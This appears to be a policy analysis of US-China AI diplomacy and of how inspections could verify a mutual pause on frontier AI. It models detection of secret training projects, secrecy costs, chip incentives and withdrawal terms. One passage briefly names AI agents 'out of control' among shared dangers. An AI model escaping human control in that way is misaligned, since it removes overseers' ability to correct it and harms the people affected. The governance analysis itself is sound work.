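Competition over chips continued throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips abroad. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, also leads the American side of the dialogue on AI risks. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, but the meeting went ahead.

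At home, the administration has preferred promises from companies to legal requirements. On 29 September, Trump and six American technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Some members of Congress want much stricter measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (in the usual sense of the word, not Trump's). Her party gained ground in the November elections, but the president could veto such a law.

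### The Chinese position

Beijing's most consistent demand is that AI stay under human control. Xi said at the White House in September that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to ensure this, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning there that regulation could hold back innovation. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because Xi named no limit on what Chinese companies may build, and almost any government could say it already keeps AI under human control.

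Beijing cares as much about sovereignty in AI as in nuclear weapons. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls on countries to respect each other's national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in their internal affairs. It also objects to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that restrict the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American export controls.

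China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Guo repeated this on 28 September while calling the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share technology and coordinate rules, which would appeal to poorer countries. The proposal did not include an inspectorate. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing, according to Asia Times.

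Even if the two governments agreed to inspections, they might disagree about who should carry them out. China has accepted inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW, and its support for the UN suggests that it would be more comfortable with an international body than with American officials. Trump's hostility to "globalist" rules suggests that his administration would be less comfortable with an international body. A body that both countries controlled equally might be a compromise, but neither government has proposed one.

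Beijing has not taken up calls to slow AI down. In May Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, and Xi has spoken in similar terms. Asia Times describes Chinese state media and commentators who said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter American controls, which they thought would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. People who see an offer of talks this way would probably see an American request to stop training as an attempt to keep China in second place.

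Chinese scholars are more hopeful about the talks, but with reservations. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the American elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China, and that officials should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, wants Washington to deal with the friction over chips first. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year's three but said it would not change the American decision to compete strategically with China. These scholars work within limits set by the Chinese government, so their optimism about one of Xi's policies is not very informative, though Zhu's doubts are perhaps more so.

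### What companies already show their own inspectors

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could see much of what whole-lab inspectors would want to see, such as tests of unreleased models and records of how AI agents behave. But the arrangement is voluntary, so a company could narrow it if the evaluators became inconvenient, and a foreign government could not rely on it.

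Chinese regulators have legal powers that American evaluators lack. Under generative AI rules in force since August 2023, the authorities can inspect a service, and its provider must explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give inspectors the technical help and data they need. Officials must keep any commercial or state secrets they learn confidential. Companies must register certain algorithms with the government before or soon after offering them to the public.

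These powers are strongest over public products, which a slowdown treaty would have the least need to inspect. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that has not reached the public. They are intended in large part to stop chatbots from producing politically forbidden material. A Chinese regulator can therefore ask detailed questions about a finished product, but these rules give it no special right to examine the experiments that led to it. Police can check network security under the separate rules that took effect in October 2026, and the Chinese government has other ways of obtaining information from a company.

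### Whether domestic inspections would help foreign ones

Domestic inspections could make foreign ones easier, because both need records in a consistent form, employees who know how to answer questions, and tests that experts trust. Trial inspections gave chemical companies practice with this before they had to admit foreign inspectors.

Triolo says that for the incident channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when an incident is serious enough to report to the other country. He suggests that technical staff in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies could do this work.

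But domestic access does not answer the main objection to foreign inspectors, which is that they could take what they learn back to their governments. An American company can sue an American evaluator who leaks its methods, but it could do very little about a Chinese official who took them back to Beijing. Chinese companies would have the same problem with American inspectors, and would also worry about breaking China's secrecy laws. In auditing, too, Chinese regulators had access to accounting firms, but Beijing did not admit American inspectors until Washington threatened to delist Chinese companies.

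Good domestic inspectors could become an excuse for refusing foreign ones. Each government could offer its own inspectors' findings as proof that its companies were following the rules, much as China, under its old audit rules, expected American regulators to rely on Chinese inspections. Such findings would offer some assurance against a company deceiving its government, but almost none against a government helping to hide the work, which is what each side would fear most.

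Letting domestic evaluators share a small part of their work may be more promising. For example, American and Chinese evaluators could run the same safety tests on their own countries' models and exchange the scores. The scores would reveal less than the training records, though each side would still wonder whether the other had tested its best model. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices could lead to this kind of sharing, but nothing he has said commits the United States to it.

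### The dispute over preparing for a treaty

Most specialists who commented on the talks expected them to stay modest. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. By this argument, China has little reason to accept a limit while it still hopes to win, nor does the United States have much reason to offer one that would help China catch up.

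Opponents of a treaty also worry that China would cheat while American companies obeyed. A good historical example is the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then built a huge secret germ-weapons programme. Western governments understood the programme properly only after defectors described it. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is strong evidence against an AI treaty that relies on promises. It also gives some support to a treaty with inspections, though inspectors might well have missed laboratories that Moscow had not declared.

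The strength of Trump's objection about lost value depends on what a treaty would limit. A ban on running existing models would destroy much of that value, since those models earn the AI companies' revenue. A ceiling on new training runs wouldn't reduce that revenue at first, but share prices could still fall sharply because investors bought shares expecting much better models.

People in the industry disagree about how worried to be. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He called on researchers to depart from the "default path" and build AI that gives people more autonomy, rather than asking them to stop.

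Researchers who want governments to prepare for verification can make their case even if both Chan and McGuire are right. IFP's fully verifiable data centre, for instance, could be built in the United States and tested by American inspectors, with no Chinese official present. Trump could approve it without accepting any international rule. The argument for starting early is that an AI accident much worse than the one at Hugging Face could change attitudes in a week, while Harack and colleagues expect the equipment to take a few years even with a serious effort. The main argument against starting early is that a working system would strengthen the case for a treaty that the administration does not want.

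## What each side would need in return

The United States and China would each weigh what they learned about the other against what they revealed about themselves, and compare the result with having no agreement. Because the United States is ahead in AI, the same rules would affect the two countries differently.

### What each would gain and lose

Inspections would show the United States how close Chinese laboratories were to its own and whether they were obeying a limit. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must choose between making a dangerous technology safe and getting it first. In the model, a state that overestimates its rival may neglect safety to go faster, while one that learns it is far behind may drop out. Inspections could therefore calm a race, though discovering that a rival was closer than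 expected would presumably intensify it.

The value of this knowledge to Washington depends on how long it expects to lead. Daley thinks an agreement to give warning of large training runs, without limiting them, could suit two countries that both fear being surprised. But a country that expected its lead to become permanent would gain little and lose the benefit of surprise. It would also reveal more valuable methods than its rival would.

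Without an agreement, the United States could still be in danger. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI, even if such power turned out to be technically impossible. Washington could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, but that promise might not bind a much stronger United States or a later president with different aims. Inspectors could show Beijing what American companies were building, but not how a future American government would use it.

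China would get early warning of an American breakthrough and a look at American methods. In return it would expose its shortage of chips and the location of its data centres. Without an agreement it could keep trying to catch up, whereas a freeze would keep it in second place. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a capable and very hostile follower is more likely than the leader to use a technology before making it safe, so the shared danger can fall if the follower catches up. A freeze that left China just behind could preserve the temptation to take that risk until the freeze ended.

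Both countries would suffer some of the harms of having no agreement. Choussat and Khoja point out that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or AI agents out of control would cause turmoil wherever the technology came from. They expect these dangers to give China a strong reason to accept mutual inspections if the United States slowed down first and offered them. That is plausible after a serious accident, but before one, the two governments may disagree about how large the danger is.

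### Gan's model of a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long this kind of bargain could last. In his main example, a follower is six months behind a leader, and both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project takes less time to catch up if it starts later in the pause.

The response window is the time a state has to act after a rival begins a secret advance. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, twice its original lag. Its progress slows as it gets closer because 81% of that progress initially comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn. After one year of the pause, catching up takes another 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months.

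Gan gives each country a score for each outcome, combining its chance of avoiding catastrophe, its share of control over advanced AI, and its costs. Each country scores 2.5 in a mutual pause and 1.0 in an open race. A country that advances secretly scores 3.2 if nobody responds in time, while the country that kept waiting scores 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, the other country restarts and both score 1.0, as in an open race.

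Suppose monitoring produces discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month when someone is cheating, and the response window is *w* months. The chance of escaping detection is then e^(−*mw*). Obeying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*)

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so a shorter response window *w* requires more monitoring *m*, which lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The critical response window is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the pause raises it.

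| Change to Gan's example | Shortest workable catch-up time | Last month the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never worth starting |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 months | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 8.94 months | 10.8 |

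Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out cooperation because the follower could catch up in 12 months from the first day. If the cost is halved, the length of the pause sets the limit at month 31.8, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a secret project could catch up.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and he also chose the cost of monitoring. His example may make an agreement between the United States and China look more worthwhile than it would be, because the follower's own research is equivalent to using only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China is known to have about 5.5% of the world's frontier chips. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and a pause would never be worth starting at the baseline cost.

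In the model, monitoring just strong enough to deter cheating catches only about 32% of secret projects in time. Even if both countries spent the most they were willing to spend at the start, the figure would be about 49%. A government that believed one undetected project could decide its future would probably not accept those odds.

A more dangerous race does not necessarily make a pause easier to sustain. Gan also uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% with racing and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. At first, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart it isn't believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the pause is then worth keeping only until month 10.4. Plan A's pause, as Gan describes it, would last five years.

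### Adding the cost of leaked secrets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out its harm to security, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. His figures allow an estimate of the effect that harm would have.

Suppose each country loses secrets worth 0.3 by letting inspectors in, whether or not anyone later cheats. That loss is a fifth of the 1.5 each country gains from cooperating. The pause would then stop being worthwhile at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss were about 0.64, neither country would agree to start the pause.

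Secrecy costs might instead grow with the amount of monitoring, because finding cheats faster probably means reading more records. An extra cost of about 20 per unit of monitoring, on top of Gan's 27, would rule out the pause from the start. Even a smaller extra cost would become harder to bear as the pause went on, because a shrinking response window requires more monitoring.

Leaks could also help the follower cheat. If Chinese inspectors took home American methods, a secret Chinese project could catch up sooner, and the United States would need more access to Chinese laboratories to deter it. Inspection tools that reveal less would therefore make access less risky to grant and preserve the time available to respond to a secret project.

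Either country can refuse, so the one with more to lose decides whether there is a deal. If losing secrecy harmed the United States by 0.8 and China by 0.2, the United States would be about 0.16 worse off at the start than in a race, while China would be about 0.44 better off. Beijing could in principle offer Washington something to make up the difference, perhaps in the trade talks that already include AI. But an offer can also invite further demands. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* warns that a government that seems too eager may face demands in unrelated political disputes. American officials would not want to make concessions on Taiwan in exchange for access to Chinese data centres.

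### Equal quotas and more chips

Equal quotas would be the simplest way to reassure both sides that neither was getting special treatment, but they could give the two countries unequal coverage. If each country could make ten visits a year, and the United States had 100 large data centres while China had 40, American inspectors could visit a quarter of the Chinese sites and Chinese inspectors only a tenth of the American ones. Beijing might ask for 25 visits to get equal coverage, which American intelligence agencies would resist. An article in War on the Rocks questions the common assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. Unequal quotas could be fairer, though an American president would have trouble explaining why more Chinese inspectors were coming to America than Americans were going to China. Either country could stop the visits at any time, but the other would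 keep what its inspectors had already learned.

Washington could offer China more AI chips in return for giving inspectors access. This would cost the United States some of its lead but bring Nvidia more customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that checking how exported chips are used could replace sweeping bans and increase American companies' revenue. Supporters of export controls in Congress would object, and Beijing might be reluctant to depend on chips that Washington could track.

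A more basic problem, according to Gan's model, is that better access to chips would let China catch up faster if it cheated. In one version, the follower relies less on the leader's discoveries, and its own research runs at 42% of the leader's pace instead of 13%. Its catch-up time starts at 7.6 months instead of 12, and the pause is worth keeping only until month 2.5. Chips offered as an inducement would therefore have to go to inspected data centres, preferably with wiring that lets them run models but not train large ones. Washington could stop future deliveries but would have little hope of recovering chips already delivered.

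### Sharing research

Under one of Gan's proposals, both countries would do the same amount of safety research during the pause, and inspectors would check that they did. This makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and in his example it extends the pause from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Monitoring could cost up to 27% more per unit before the extension disappeared. China would probably have to increase its effort more, since Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. American companies might object if checking their safety work revealed how their models were built. Either country could stop its research later, but both would keep what they had already learned.

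A more generous deal would also include sharing useful technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that gives a follower some discoveries if the follower stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised help with civil nuclear energy to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader cannot end the race just by paying the follower. A follower that receives all the money at once can take it and resume the race. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the follower close enough to race again if the leader breaks its promise. If the follower cheats, the leader can withhold new discoveries, but it cannot take back what it has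 already shared.

If being first is very valuable, this exchange can work only when the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead doesn't need to offer anything in return for the follower's restraint, and a follower close behind may prefer to race. Stafford and Trager do not study how to measure research gains in practice, so their model cannot be used to tell whether the current American lead is the right size.

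The United States would bear most of the burden of this exchange. AI companies would object to giving away products they could sell, and security officials would worry about military uses. Nuclear cooperation drew similar criticism, and *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether it did more harm than good. China might also object, because in this model the follower gives up a technology that the leader may continue to develop. Access to American medical or scientific AI would be poor compensation for permanent military inferiority.

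### A right to leave

Either government would be more likely to sign if it knew it could leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed term, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Negotiators would need to write this right to withdraw into the treaty, because international law generally doesn't allow withdrawal from a treaty that has no provision for it.

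Finke suggests four months' notice because a country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to compete, and members would need to be free to respond before it finished building a frontier data centre. The fastest construction of one so far took about four months. The proposed notice period is shorter than those in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements in the study Finke cites.

The country that stayed in would bear most of the burden, because it would have restrained its companies for a rival that might leave as soon as the treaty became inconvenient. People who want a pause lasting decades would object, and companies that expected the pause to end could prepare to restart at full speed. Inspections would also have to continue until the notice period ended, to make sure the departing country did not restart early.

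A right to withdraw from the treaty would protect a country's sovereignty better than it would protect its secrets, because leaving would not erase what inspectors had learned. The other side would find it hard to take this right away, since that would require changing the treaty.

### A neutral inspectorate

A neutral body might reduce the fear of spying. Daley proposes a secretariat, run jointly by the two countries, that would receive only narrowly defined records about chip use. The countries would decide in advance what counted as a serious breach. For chip factories, Aarne and Petrie suggest having a representative of each major group of countries on site at all times, so that no group has to trust another's staff.

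Both countries would have to pay for the organisation and accept seeing less of the evidence themselves. The Trump administration would be more likely than Beijing to object. Either government could later undermine the organisation by withholding money or refusing entry to its staff.

A neutral body could also slow the response to cheating. In Gan's example, each of the first two months that a country delays restarting shortens the useful life of the pause by about four months. A committee that spent two months arguing over a suspicious training run could therefore do as much damage as the secrecy it was meant to protect. The treaty could let a country prepare to restart as soon as the inspectorate reported a serious problem, without waiting for the committee to agree on what the report meant.

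### Starting with a few sites

The two countries could begin with inspections at a few data centres that they had both declared. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could also start early, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says their effectiveness is unclear. Inspectors could combine them with chip counts. The two countries could warn each other of large training runs before agreeing to limit any.

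The companies that owned the first sites would bear most of the cost and might object if their competitors were exempt. Governments could compensate them or choose sites from several companies. Either government could end the trial without losing much. That makes the trial easier to accept, but it also means the trial would prove little about how they would behave when more was at stake.

This preparation would be most useful before a pause began. Once development stopped, the response window would start to shrink, leaving no time to spend months arguing over badges and equipment. Daley cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later used in the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

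The governments would have to agree in advance when to add more sites, or the first few could become the only ones.

### Threats instead of offers

A government can also threaten to punish refusal, as Washington did when it said it would delist Chinese companies. For AI, Choussat and Khoja propose using both export controls and sabotage. In Gan's example, a threat that lowered the follower's score for racing from 1.0 to 0.7 would extend the pause from month 18.9 to about month 23.

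That calculation assumes the threat doesn't change how the follower sees the inspectors. If Beijing concluded that the inspectors were choosing sabotage targets, and this added about 0.5 to the downside of admitting them, the extra months would disappear. A larger increase would leave the agreement weaker than it would be without the threat.

Threats also work only if the target believes cooperation will end them, and the blacklisting of the chipmaker YMTC gave China reason to doubt that. A country that already fears American domination may even see pressure as evidence that it needs to race harder or strike first.

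Penalties are more promising inside an agreement both sides have accepted. Daley suggests responding to violations with closer inspections or by suspending access to each other's markets. If these penalties applied to American violations too, Beijing would have less reason to see them as an ultimatum. But American companies could then lose access to the Chinese market if their own government cheated, so some would probably lobby against the treaty.
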